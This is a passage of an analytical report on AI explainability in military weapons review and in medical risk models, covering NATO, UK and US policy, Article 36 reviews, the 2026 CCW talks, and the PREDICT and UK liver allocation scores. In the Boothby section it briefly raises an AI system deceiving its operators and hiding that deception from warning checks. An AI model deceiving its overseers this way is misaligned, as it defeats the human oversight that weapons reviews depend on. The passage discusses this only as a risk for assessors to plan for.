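| Neural network that reads camera images | Testers can measure it, for terrain and weather like those in the trials | A post-hoc method has to supply it, and someone has to check that it is faithful |
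| Language model that summarises reports for a targeting officer | Testers can measure it on sample reports, but new wording may change the output | The model can write one, which may not match its computation |

Designers can print a tree's target profile, whereas even the profile is hard to state for a network. They know which pictures they labelled "launcher", but they have to infer which features make the network apply that label to a new picture.

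The ICRC's paper does not cover decision-support software, which recommends targets to a person who then decides. For that software, an assessor has to rely on national policy and the general duties of people who plan attacks.

### What NATO, Britain and the United States require

NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021. The principle of explainability and traceability commits members to AI applications that are "appropriately understandable and transparent", partly through review methods, sources and procedures that others can examine. It also covers verification and validation by NATO or its members. An assessor would look for a documented trail from the training data through the design choices to the tests, and for a check of that trail by someone outside the project. A network can have an excellent trail even if nobody can read its decision paths. The word "appropriately"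 leaves each member to decide how much understanding is required.

The UK Ministry of Defence turned its ethical principles for AI into orders for defence staff in *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, which applies to every defence project that includes AI. One of the five principles is understanding. According to the ministry's 2022 policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, this means that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in the means of doing so. How much a person needs to understand depends on their job. An operator might need to know how the system fails and when not to use it, while an engineer needs to know much more.

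The 2022 paper also accepts that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain fully. For these, it allows an audit of either the system or its outputs, to a level that satisfies the people formally accountable. An assessor of the imaginary drone could therefore approve a neural network on its strike record alone if the accountable officer agreed, although the ICRC's wording about functioning would require more.

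JSP 936 distinguishes what staff "must" do from what they "should" do, but its cover note calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Teams that cannot yet meet a requirement should understand the risk and plan how to comply. The UK Ministry of Defence has declined to publish a list of acceptable systems because it says compliance depends on how a system does its task, not on what the task is. An assessor would need to see the ethical risk assessment, the model card (a standard summary of what a model is for and how it performs), the name of the senior officer responsible for AI, and any plan for closing gaps. The ministry promised to review the directive at least every two years, which made a review of the November 2024 version due by November 2026.

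In 2020 the US Department of Defense, now called the Department of War, adopted a principle that AI should be "traceable", so that relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of the technology and can audit its methods, data and documentation. Directive 3000.09 of January 2023 applies this idea to weapons. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. It also calls for technologies and data sources that relevant personnel can audit and explain, and for controls that trained operators can readily understand. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

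The Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, or ARI, still treated the directive as current policy in a 2026 paper for Congress. In January 2026 the department issued an AI strategy, and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called for adoption at "wartime speed". ARI reads this as a change in priorities, a judgement that delay is worse than fielding systems whose safety and oversight remain unsettled. An assessor would still apply the directive and ask who the "relevant personnel" are, what they can explain and how anyone has checked, though the directive gives no measure for any of these.

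### How a legal weapons review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a treaty of 1977, obliges member states to check new weapons during development or purchase. They have to determine whether using the weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the treaty but reviews weapons under its own rules. Each state reviews its own weapons, and few publish the results. Procedures differ, but a review covers roughly these steps:

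1. A military lawyer sets out what the weapon is and the normal or expected circumstances of its use: against which targets, in what surroundings and in what manner.
2. The lawyer checks whether a treaty or custom bans the weapon outright, as with chemical weapons and blinding lasers, or because it causes unnecessary suffering.
3. Testers report how accurately and reliably the weapon performs. The lawyer uses the results to judge whether forces can direct it at military objectives and limit its effects.
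4. The lawyer advises for or against the weapon, or recommends limits on its use, which the armed forces pass on to the units that receive it.
5. If someone later changes the weapon in a way that alters its function or effects, the state reviews it again.

The ICRC holds that an autonomous weapon must be understandable, predictable and explainable for a reviewer to do this work. An explanation would help in most of the steps. The lawyer cannot describe the weapon without one, and testers can use it to choose difficult cases. When the drone strikes two tankers in trials, the limit on its use depends on why it did so. If it mistook the cylindrical tank for a launch tube, commanders should keep it away from roads that tankers use. If glare obscured the camera's view, they should not fly it at noon.

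How much work a repeat review takes depends on the model class. When engineers revise a points score, the reviewer can compare the old and new cards and see that radio signals now count for 3 points instead of 2. When they retrain a network, nearly every weight changes and the reviewer can learn almost nothing by comparing them, so the testers have to repeat the trials. A weapon that keeps learning in the field could need another review before reviewers finish the previous one.

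William Boothby, a retired British air commodore and former deputy director of the Royal Air Force's legal services, notes in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) that reviewers need to consider only the intended circumstances of use. Trials should therefore reproduce the kind, source and quantity of data that the system will receive, as well as the tasks it will perform. He also wants testers to confirm that the system will reliably warn its operator when it is not working as designed, whether because of bias, hacking, deception by the AI or another cause. To do this, he writes, they need a complete list of the factors that can make an AI system perform badly.

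Probably no one can write that list, given the incompleteness that Doshi-Velez and Kim described. The warning also cannot work for every cause, because an operator could hardly rely on a deceptive system to report its own deception.

Boothby also raises the problem of linked systems. One model might find vehicles in drone footage, a second might match them with intercepted radio calls, and a third might rank them as targets. There might be a satisfactory explanation for each model but none for the behaviour of the whole chain, and a reviewer who examined the models separately would miss this.

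Commanders usually do not repeat this work. In the Lieber Institute article, Boothby writes that they may assume the state has issued them a lawful system, as long as they stay within the limits that come with it. The reviewer therefore most needs an account of how the weapon works, and the commander mostly receives the limits that follow from that account.

### Whether test results can replace an explanation

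Boothby asks whether acceptable test results are enough when nobody knows how the system turns its input into its output. He worries that the system may reach right answers for the wrong reasons, and later apply the same logic with disastrous results.

Suppose the imaginary drone uses a neural network, and crews in the test valley always cover their launchers with camouflage nets. The network learns to look for nets, and the drone strikes 96 of 100 launchers. In the next valley, farmers stretch similar nets over their trailers, which the drone could mistake for launchers. The trials did not reveal this fault because every net in the test valley covered a launcher. It is the same kind of fault as the asthma rule, but nobody can read it in the network. An engineer could have found it by digitally removing the nets from the test pictures and seeing the number of launchers recognised fall from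 96 to 40.

Defenders of testing can reasonably reply that trials over farmland would also have exposed the fault, and that a drone reviewers had approved only for the first valley should not be flying over the second. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017 to find objects in drone footage, gives them some support. According to ARI, the project's image-recognition software had learned mainly from footage of Afghanistan and was of little use for watching refugee movements in Ukraine. Maven's operators then added satellite images of Ukraine to the training data. Performance in the field revealed the problem, and ARI does not mention anyone needing an account of the network's inner steps.

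That answer is weaker against an enemy, who will try to push a system outside the conditions its makers tested. ARI cites research in which pieces of tape on a stop sign made an image-recognition system classify it as a speed-limit sign. An opponent who discovered that the drone responds to nets could hang one over a bus. Tests cover only the situations that testers think of, and a faithful explanation can help them find situations they missed. An unfaithful one could lead them to test the wrong situations, so the explanation also needs checking.

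Boothby expects states to treat trust as a matter of degree, and he does not conclude that armed forces must reject every unexplained system. He suggests that states set thresholds for different uses, which testers would then apply. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might require ten, and other uses of force would probably require a high or very high score. This proposal is close to a pass mark, but it doesn't include a way to measure trust. A score of eight could mean that the drone is right 80% of the time, that an engineer can explain 80% of its strikes, or something else.

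He also considers the objection that people make mistakes too. He replies that others can identify, understand and learn from human errors, while the cause of an AI error may stay hidden. Evidence that people often misreport their own reasons weakens this comparison, and an investigator can at least rerun a model with the net removed.

In *Algorithmic Fog of War* (2021), Jonathan Kwik and Tom van Engers argue that armed forces want AI for complicated tasks in changing surroundings, and that such tasks push designers towards opaque models. The law does not ban these models in themselves. But to meet their legal duties, reviewers and commanders need to foresee what a weapon will do before an attack, and investigators need to find out afterwards why it did what it did. They conclude that a fully opaque model could make these duties so hard to meet that using it would violate the law.

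Their argument has consequences for criminal responsibility. War-crimes prosecutors generally have to prove a person's state of mind, such as intent or knowledge. A commander who launched the drone in good faith and could not have foreseen that it would hit a farm trailer may have committed no crime, and the engineers may not have either.

The best reply is that the law judges commanders on what they knew or should have known when they acted, and a test record can supply that knowledge. If trials showed that the drone strikes 2 in 100 fuel tankers, a commander who sends it over a busy fuel depot cannot claim that such a strike was unforeseeable. Nobody needs an explanation of the network's decision to establish that the launch was reckless. This reply works for the kinds of error that appeared in the trials. It does not help with the nets, where the harm was unforeseeable because nobody had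 looked inside the model. It also does not tell the air force how to prevent the next such strike.

In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain*, Nathan Wood (2024) doubts that explainability matters as much as the ICRC and the Pentagon suggest. He points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI, so the demand for explainability is irrelevant to them, and that most military AI is simple enough to meet it easily. For opaque systems, he argues that explanations mainly help the people who design and repair them. Operators in the field gain much less, and they may trust a system too readily because someone has called it explainable. Wood considers good teamwork between people and machines more important. He warns against expecting too much from research on explanations, though he does not oppose it.

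The record of the Patriot air-defence system supports part of his case. ARI classes the Patriot among older systems built from "IF-THEN" rules, whose behaviour engineers can in principle specify and trace. During the Iraq war, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet, and the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact. The army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Later, a tactical director ordered launchers to "ready" to prepare them, and the system automatically fired at another friendly aircraft. According to a study that ARI quotes, the director either did not know that the system would do this or did not remember it in the moment. The readable rules did not prevent the mistake. But the director lacked knowledge of how the system worked in that moment, so the incident also shows that users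 need some of this knowledge, preferably from training long before an emergency.

Wood's argument is weakest where software proposes targets and a person has to approve each one. That person is there to catch the software's errors and may have information it lacks. An officer who reads that the software chose a vehicle "because of the net" can reject the target if she knows that local farmers use nets. If she gets just a confidence score of 94%, she can only decide whether to trust the software in general. The explanation helps her only if it accurately reflects why the software chose the target and she has enough time to consider it. Experiments are needed to test whether explanations make people better at catching errors, and Wood could turn out to be right about many users.

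### Certification and a five-second rule

ARI wrote its proposals partly in response to the American war with Iran in early 2026. It cites press reports that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, as part of the Maven Smart System during the strikes. ARI describes Maven as software that presents possible targets, while people decide what to do about them. It also says the campaign produced documented targeting errors, and that it is still unclear whether analysts had the capacity to assess the software's recommendations.

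ARI does not trace any particular error to a recommendation by the software. Its evidence on the pace of targeting is also uneven. It cites a podcast discussion from March 2026 for the claim that automation allowed more strikes than human planning could sustain, but its footnote for "recent reporting" on the faster generation of targets cites works from 2014 and 2016. The Iran case therefore shows only that reporters have described AI as part of the targeting process. Finding out whether AI contributed to a mistaken strike would require records of what the software recommended, what data it used and what the analyst saw.

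ARI asks Congress to require certification *before* the government awards a contract. The developer would have to show that its system meets standards for privacy, robustness, oversight, verification and explainability. A compulsory model card would then record:

- what data the developer used for training and where that data has gaps
- the conditions in which testers have validated the system
- the conditions in which its performance should get worse
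- the failures that testing has revealed
- the uses for which the system is suitable and those for which it is not

The timing is the best part of the proposal. ARI argues that by the time a weapon is in service, earlier choices about data and design largely determine how well people can oversee it, and the programme has acquired supporters. If Maven had come with a card that listed footage from Afghanistan and no validation in Europe, commanders would have known of the risk before they tried it in Ukraine.

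Explainability gets less attention. ARI names it as a standard but sets no test or threshold for it, and the items on the card describe training data and performance. A developer could fill in every line for the network that looks for nets without discovering that it does so. An assessor could also require the card to list the main features behind the system's choices and show what happens when testers remove each one. The card would become out of date whenever the developer changed the model, so a purchase contract would need to require a new card each time.

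ARI also proposes requiring at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous system uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the requirement when a mission demanded it, if they notified Congress. Defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay, such as those that shoot down incoming missiles, would be exempt. The law would make human approval the default, and anyone who wanted to remove it would have to justify doing so.

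The five-second minimum comes from research on how quickly people grasp a situation. ARI reports that people cannot build a minimal picture in less than about three seconds, that their understanding improves until about seven seconds, and that extra time helps less after that. One of the two studies it cites tested drivers of automated cars in a laboratory, so the numbers may not apply to an operator who has to tell a launcher from a tanker on a grainy screen. ARI also argues that in the Patriot case the distinction between automatic and manual modes became meaningless at ten seconds or less, which gives little support to a minimum of five.

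ARI accepts that five seconds is a minimum and does not guarantee real oversight. Operators would also need training, a command culture that encourages them to question the machine, and screens that show the basis of its recommendations. A person reading at an ordinary speed of about 240 words a minute can read 20 words in five seconds, which leaves no time to look at the picture. An explanation such as "Wheeled vehicle with long tube; radio signal matches launcher; net hides the rear" would fit. Any check of whether this explanation was faithful would have to happen long before the attack. The FDA, by comparison, does not count a doctor's review of software that predicts a heart attack within the next 24 hours, because it considers the situation too urgent.

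### The 2026 weapons conference

No treaty on autonomous weapons yet contains the explanation requirements that the ICRC wants. States have discussed such weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement.

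The July 2026 draft covered a weapon's effects and its functioning in separate paragraphs, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). Paragraph 32 would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if people could not anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. Paragraph 39(c) would also require the weapon's operation and functioning to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. A maker could try to satisfy paragraph 32 with trials alone, but paragraph 39(c) would give an assessor grounds to ask how the weapon works. It would still need a definition of "explainability" that two assessors could apply in the same way.

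The wording on functioning was uncertain during the talks. In comments on an earlier version, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots asked the group to restore text on the same four concepts, arguing that people cannot adequately understand a weapon's effects without them. The ICRC then urged states to keep paragraph 39(c). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to its chair's remarks in a UN transcript. Because the ICRC was commenting on the draft, anyone who wants to rely on the paragraph should check its wording in the final report.

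The report went to the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November. After five days of talks that ran into 21 November, the 128 participating states agreed to start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). Nearly 100 countries had supported negotiations on a legally binding ban, and Human Rights Watch called the result "disappointing". Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the lack of a treaty mandate to American and Russian opposition. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the agreement does not settle whether any new measures will be legally binding.

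## A test based on explaining every part and every combination

None of these laws and policies defines "explainable" precisely enough for an auditor to use. In December 2025 Merry and colleagues proposed a criterion meant to supply that definition. A manufacturer would submit an explanation in a set form. A regulator would check each piece of it and approve the model, reject it or limit it to research.

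They define an explanation as a representation of a model in some language, for some audience and for some purpose. A model is explainable if it has an accurate explanation that the audience can understand and that achieves the purpose. On this definition, a claim that a model is explainable is incomplete unless it specifies the audience and the purpose. "Asthma takes off two points" may be enough for a doctor deciding whether to overrule the pneumonia score, but a statistician deciding whether those two points are sound needs a different explanation.

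### The steps of the test

The examiner first draws the model as a graph. The nodes are the inputs, operations and output, and the arrows show how data flows between them. The graph has no loops, so anyone can compute the nodes in order, starting from the inputs. A node can hold any operation, such as a weighted sum in a regression or a threshold like "over 65?" in a tree.

The examiner then splits the graph into parts and annotates each with a claim about what the part does and evidence that the claim is true of the model. In one of the paper's examples, a part computes *f*(age) = *β*₁(age − 50)² + *β*₀, where *β*₁ is positive. The claim is that this part creates a U-shaped risk curve with its lowest point at age 50. The evidence is that the slope, 2*β*₁(age − 50), is zero at 50 and rises with age. Patients can read the claim and leave the evidence for a mathematician to check, much as they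 can understand what a drug does without reading the clinical trials.

Algebra gives the strongest evidence because it shows that the claim must hold, but it works only for small parts. For larger parts, examiners have to experiment. They can remove the part, vary its weights, feed it many inputs or replace it with a simpler equivalent, then check whether the model behaves as the claim predicts. These experiments show only that the claim fits the inputs tested. Attribution scores, which rate how much each input mattered, can be evidence for a claim but are not claims themselves.

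Next the examiner explains how the parts combine. Suppose one part turns age into a risk factor of 2 and another turns blood pressure into a factor of 3. The model might add them to get 5 or multiply them to get 6, and nobody can tell which from the two parts alone, so every combination needs its own annotation with a claim and evidence. The examiner annotates larger and larger combinations until a single annotation covers the whole model from inputs to output.

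Finally, the examiner checks two kinds of coverage. Structural coverage is complete when every node, and every arrow leaving it, belongs to an annotated part. In a small example from the paper, one input feeds two middle nodes, which both feed the output. If someone annotates only the route through one middle node, that node and the output are covered. The other middle node is not covered, and neither is the input, because one of its arrows leads outside the annotated route. Structural coverage is therefore 2 out of 4 nodes, or 50%. Compositional coverage is complete when every junction has a valid annotation.

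A model passes if someone can produce an explanation that covers every part and every combination of parts. Until then, the two coverage figures show how much is left to explain. Merry and colleagues warn against relying on partial coverage, since nobody knows in advance which part of a model is most important to explain.

### Four models put through the test

A regression with five variables passes this test easily. Each part is one input and its weight. The claim about each part is that every extra unit of the input adds the weight to the result, and the evidence is the weight. The parts meet at a single junction, where the claim is that their five contributions are added together.

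In a regression with 10,000 variables, those claims about individual parts are just as easy to write and just as true, but explaining how the parts combine is harder. "All 10,000 contributions add up" is correct, but Merry and colleagues reject it because the reader learns from it only that the model is linear. A maker could do better by sorting the variables into groups, such as laboratory results, medicines and habits, then explaining how the variables combine within each group and how the groups combine. If a program generated the variables automatically, there may be no meaningful groups.

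A decision tree passes this test. Each part is a route from the tree's first condition to a final answer, and the claim about it takes the form "if these conditions hold, the prediction is *y*". The route itself is the evidence for that claim. The only claim needed about how the routes combine is that exactly one route matches any patient.

The paper's example of a failure is a small dense network with 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 1 output, which has 4 × 16 + 16 × 16 + 16 × 1 = 336 connections. Every unit feeds every unit in the next layer, so the wiring doesn't show where one part ends and another begins. Any subset of the connections might be a part with its own function, and there are 2³³⁶ subsets, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁰¹. Merry and colleagues conclude that finding the meaningful ones is intractable. They are more hopeful about sparse networks, in which a unit might feed only 3 of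 the next 16 and the missing connections suggest boundaries between parts.

### A heart-risk model explained in full

Merry and colleagues then applied the criterion to PREDICT, a model that about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices use. It estimates the chance that someone aged 30 to 74 will have a heart attack, a stroke or a related event within five years. Its developers derived it from the records of 401,752 patients, who had 15,386 such events. It uses Cox regression, a standard method for modelling how soon events happen, and has 12 predictors, 3 interaction terms and separate weights for women and men.

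The model adds up a person's contributions to get a total, *η*, and converts it to a risk:

risk = 1 − *S*^(e^*η*)

Here *S* is the chance that a person with average measurements and no other risk factors gets through five years without an event. For women it is 0.9832, so such a woman has a risk of 1.7%. Because the contributions add up inside an exponent, each one multiplies the hazard, the rate at which events happen. Smoking multiplies a woman's hazard by 1.86 and brings her risk to 3.1%. If she also has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that multiplies the hazard by 2.44, her risk is 7.4%.

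The explanation has 12 part-level annotations, one for each predictor. Four other annotations explain how the predictors combine within groups: demographics, clinical measurements, smoking and other illnesses, and treatments. One overall annotation states that the four groups add up to *η* and that the formula turns *η* into a risk. The paper reports that the annotations cover every part and every combination, and concludes that PREDICT passes.

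One annotation covers a pattern much like the asthma rule. In PREDICT, taking blood pressure medicine raises the hazard by 40% in women and 34% in men. The annotation explains that doctors prescribe these medicines to people who are already at high risk, so readers should not conclude that the medicine does harm. This explanation is helpful and very likely true, but the evidence attached to it is the model's weights, which prove that the medicine raises the score but not why. The reason is what matters most to a doctor, and establishing it requires evidence from outside the model.

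An AI tool, Perplexity, produced the first draft after 2 minutes of prompting and 15 minutes of processing. Merry and colleagues spent about two hours refining it and then checked it against the original publications. Where the paper should give the number of hours for that check, it has an unfilled placeholder. They argue that the origin of an explanation does not matter as long as people verify it, and they count their readers among the verifiers. A reader who does the sums will find mistakes:

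- The claim about smoking gives former smokers a 15–25% higher risk. The evidence printed below it gives hazard ratios of 1.09 and 1.08, which means 8–9%.
- The claim about diabetes is that it roughly doubles the hazard at age 40 and multiplies it by about 1.4 at age 70. For women, the paper's own weights give e^(0.544 − 0.0223 × (age − 56.1)), which is about 2.5 at age 40 and 1.3 at age 70.
- One interaction term, for the way medicine weakens the effect of blood pressure, appears in both the blood-pressure annotation and the medicine annotation. Anyone who adds up the parts as written will count it twice. For a man on medicine whose pressure is 40 points above average, the extra count would make his hazard about 19% too low.

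These errors are in the explanation, and PREDICT itself still calculates each patient's risk correctly. The double count shows why combinations need their own check, since each of the two annotations is right on its own but their sum is wrong. The format made the errors easy to find by putting each claim next to its evidence, but the paper still reported 100% coverage with the errors in place. An assessor should treat a coverage figure as a count of the annotations written, and test the annotations separately. One way is to rebuild the model from the claims alone and compare its outputs with the original's for a few thousand patients.

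### What the criterion leaves to judgement

Merry and colleagues present the criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so a model that fails it may still be explainable in some other way. A regulator who rejected every model that failed would be applying a stricter rule than their argument supports, though there may be good reasons to put the burden of proof on manufacturers.

The toy pneumonia network shows how a dense network might be explained without working out what either of its two intermediate units means. For patients with normal blood pressure, the network uses three yes-or-no inputs, so there are only eight kinds of patient. Running it on all eight shows that, with the cut-off at 0.75, it keeps in hospital only those who are over 65, breathing fast and free of asthma. Because every case has been checked, this rule fully describes the network's decisions for these patients.

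Whether this account satisfies the criterion depends on whether an examiner may treat the whole network as one part. Merry and colleagues write that the lowest-level annotations explain "primitive" parts, but they do not define the word. If a part can be any size, a vendor could label a network with billions of weights "this part estimates the risk of death" and offer the network's test results as evidence. Every part would then have an explanation, but the examiner would learn nothing about how the network works. The examiner therefore has to decide how small the parts must be.

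The figure of 10¹⁰¹ candidate parts is also weaker evidence than it seems that dense networks are too hard to explain. A regression with 10,000 variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ subsets of connections, a number with more than 3,000 digits, yet its parts are obvious. The number of subsets matters only if someone has to try them one by one. Merry and colleagues themselves cite work on "circuits", groups of connections inside a network that researchers identify by removing or altering them and watching what changes. Dense networks may well be too hard to explain in practice, but the evidence for that has to come from failed attempts to explain them.

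Large trees raise a problem of consistency. A tree with 10,000 final answers has 10,000 routes, each with a true claim, and the junction claim is still that exactly one route applies. Such a tree seems to pass, although its junction claim is as uninformative about the model as "all 10,000 contributions add up". The tree is easier to explain for a single patient, whose route might include only about 14 tests, whereas a patient's score in the regression includes 10,000 terms. This is a good reason to prefer the tree at an inquest into a single death, but the criterion is supposed to establish that someone can explain the whole model, and nobody can hold 10,000 routes in mind. Merry and colleagues allow that a tree fails if its author cannot form a claim for some route, so a strict examiner might fail this one.

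Merry and colleagues accept the 10,000-variable regression's junction claim as formally valid but still reject it as useless to most audiences, so meeting the formal checklist is not enough by itself. They admit to using "tractable" loosely and set no upper limit on a model's size. In their view, a model is small enough if its maker can produce an explanation that the audience accepts. Numerical measures of complexity can indicate that a model will be hard to explain, but they do not determine whether it passes the test.

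The choice of audience affects which models pass. Merry and colleagues wrote the PREDICT explanation for computing academics experienced with predictive models, and they did not test whether doctors or patients could use it. A vendor could name its own engineers as the audience and pass with a document that no ward doctor would understand. To prevent this, the regulator should set the audience and the purpose before the vendor submits anything.

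### The UK's liver score

A model can also pass the test and still be based on a bad decision about whom to help. Since March 2018 the UK has used a formula called the Transplant Benefit Score to decide which adults get the first offer of many donated livers. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) defines the score as a patient's expected survival with the liver on offer minus their expected survival without a transplant. It lists 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor that go into the score. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes building one statistical model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant, then simulating the effect of the combined score on patients whose data were not used to build the models.

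These are regressions, which people usually call interpretable. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist, and his team were outsiders who knew enough about the formula to build a web app that calculates it. But seven patient charities complained in PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) that the weight given to each variable was unclear, and asked for a peer review of the calculation.

In 2024 researchers published a model of how the score treats different ages, based on 1,808 patients from the Scottish transplant unit and some synthetic data. Standard measures of liver disease showed the two age groups to be equally ill, but the score ranked them very differently:

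| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The predictions after a transplant are almost the same because the calculation stops at five years, or 1,826 days, and most patients survive that long with a new liver. The score therefore depends almost entirely on how soon a patient would die without one. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues trace the effect on younger patients to this five-year cap in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* The developers chose five years because data for that period were readily available.

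Suppose a 30-year-old would live 861 days without a transplant and 30 years with one, while a 65-year-old would live 263 days without one and 12 years with one. The younger patient would gain more than 27 years and the older one about 11. When only the first five years count, the younger patient can gain at most 965 days and the older one 1,563, so the older patient gets the liver.

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned through official channels that a five-year cap would understate the benefit to younger patients. The warning did not change the cap. In November 2023 the Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient, had learned of the score by accident and found that her liver doctors did not know how it worked. Narayanan and colleagues report that when she asked the health service for an explanation, staff repeatedly told her she would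 not understand. She learned how the score treated younger patients by trying out the web app.

A liver specialist exaggerated in telling the newspaper that no one under 45 could score highly enough to get priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant replied that over three years 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because the score ranked them first, and another 285 by other routes. agediscrimination.info's *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times* adds that younger patients already waited longer before the score existed.

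Whether the age effect is a fault depends on what the score is for. The group that recommended it had to find the system with both the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list. If preventing deaths on the list matters most, it makes sense to give priority to people who would otherwise die within a year, many of whom are older, but if years of life matter most, the cap defeats that goal.

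The record on deaths is fairly good but hard to interpret. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, between 6% and 12% of patients, depending on the year, died on the list or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining it. Before the change, the range was 10% to 11%. Narayanan and colleagues accept that the new system saves more lives than the old one, but suspect that some of the gain may come from the simultaneous switch to a single national list.

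The score had another fault, which affected patients with liver cancer. Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* that, all else equal, the score predicted that a patient with cancer would survive *longer* on the waiting list than one without. For roughly the first three years of the scheme, patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score. The developers had fitted separate regressions for patients with and without cancer, using different data, so no single weight in either regression looked wrong. The transplant service updated the estimates in October 2022.

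### Which step would have caught the faults

The check on individual weights would have missed both faults, because an annotation such as "each extra year of age changes the predicted survival by this much" would have been true. A plain claim about the output, such as "this regression predicts survival over the next five years", would have been more useful. It is enough to make a reader ask about people who would live for forty years, as the patient group did in 2015. The criterion has no step for cases where the audience understands an explanation but objects to what the model does.

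Compositional coverage gives the best chance of catching the cancer fault. The switch that sends each patient to one of two sets of regressions is a junction, so it needs its own claim and evidence. An examiner who changed only "no cancer" to "cancer" for one patient would have seen the predicted survival go up.

The age effect also arises at a junction, where the calculation subtracts one prediction from the other. A lenient examiner would accept the claim that "the score is survival with a transplant minus survival without one", because it is true. A better claim would be that predicted survival after a transplant barely varies, so the ranking mostly reflects how soon patients would die without one. Supporting that claim would require running the score on patients of different ages, as the researchers did in 2024. The criterion would have guaranteed that the age effect was found only if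 the regulator had asked for a claim about age. An assessor should therefore list patient groups in advance and require an annotation that describes how the whole model treats each of them.

The simplest safeguard would have been to judge the explanation by its purpose. With the cap in place, an explanation would pass if it were meant to show how the transplant service calculates the score, but fail if it were meant to show that livers go to the people who gain the most years of life, because the model does not count those years.

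What the graph includes also matters, because the regressions are only one part of the decision. When a liver becomes available, a random draw sends it to the main list with 90% probability. Otherwise it goes to a separate list, which ranks patients with less common complications by waiting time. On the main list, only patients within 20 kg of the donor's weight are eligible. A patient may have missed out on the liver at one of these steps, and a graph of the regressions alone would not show why.

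An explanation can become outdated when the model changes. In May 2023 the transplant service set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero for patients without cancer. The October 2025 policy still lists inpatient status among the inputs, with no note of the change.

A later official review recommended in its September 2025 draft that the scheme stop using age as an unadjusted variable and adopt a simpler score based on need, according to *NLOS*, PSC Support's response to the draft. The draft also recommended an appeals process and a tool that patients and others could use to calculate scores themselves. Such a tool would let any patient repeat Meredith's experiment. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had finished its review and that the work was moving into implementation.

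## Comparing model classes on a single scale

In the coverage test, an examiner judges one model at a time and decides when it is too big to explain. A regulator comparing one company's points score with another's neural network might prefer a single measure that ranks every kind of model. Researchers have tried ranking models by size, how well people can work out their outputs by hand, and how much computing it takes to answer questions about them, but these measures rank the model classes differently.

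### Size

Researchers usually measure size within one class, by counting a tree's leaves (its final answers) or a regression's variables. Jo, Aghaei and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees*, needed a measure that worked across classes, because they wanted to know how much accuracy people give up when they choose a small tree over a more complex model. They defined *decision complexity* as the smallest number of parameters a model needs to make a prediction about a new case. In practice they count:

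- for a decision tree, every node, which includes both tests and leaves
- for a regression, every variable, plus one if the model adds a constant (the intercept) to every total
- for a random forest, the nodes of all its trees
- for a neural network, every connection between units

The table applies these rules to four models. The network is the small dense one that Merry and colleagues considered too hard to explain. It has 4 inputs, two layers of 16 units and 1 output.

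| Model | Decision complexity | Work for one patient |
|---|---|---|
| Regression with 12 variables and an intercept | 13 | 12 multiplications and a sum |
| Full tree, four tests deep (15 tests, 16 leaves) | 31 | 4 tests |
| Dense network, 4-16-16-1 | 336 | 336 multiplications, plus sums |
| Forest of 500 such trees | 15,500 | 2,000 tests and a vote |

By this measure, the network is about 46 times simpler than the forest. But a doctor can read any branch in the forest, while the network's units may not correspond to any named concept.

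The same thing happened with real data. Jo and colleagues trained several kinds of model to predict reoffending, income and credit risk. Their neural network had 700, 1,300 and 2,100 connections on the three tasks. A single decision tree, grown by a standard method with no limit on its depth, had on average 779, 5,101 and 329 nodes, so the network counted as simpler than the tree on the first two tasks. But in the same table, the researchers also gave their own judgement of how easily a person could follow each model, and they rated the tree "medium" and the network "low". They say that decision complexity captures only part of what makes a model easy to follow, but a regulator who overrules the measure whenever its result looks wrong is relying on intuition again.

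Counting every node in a tree also doesn't fit their definition, which concerns what the model needs for one new case. In the four-level tree, a patient's case goes through only four of the tree's tests and one leaf, and the other 26 nodes have no effect on it. By that count, the tree is simpler than the regression, which uses all 12 variables every time. The count for one patient suits an inquest, but a hospital deciding whether to buy the model would be better served by the count for the whole tree.

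Another weakness is that the measure treats all parts as equal. A doctor can compare the test "over 65?" with what she knows about pneumonia, but she can't do the same with a weight in a network's second layer, which multiplies a number that the first layer produced.

### Working out the answer by hand

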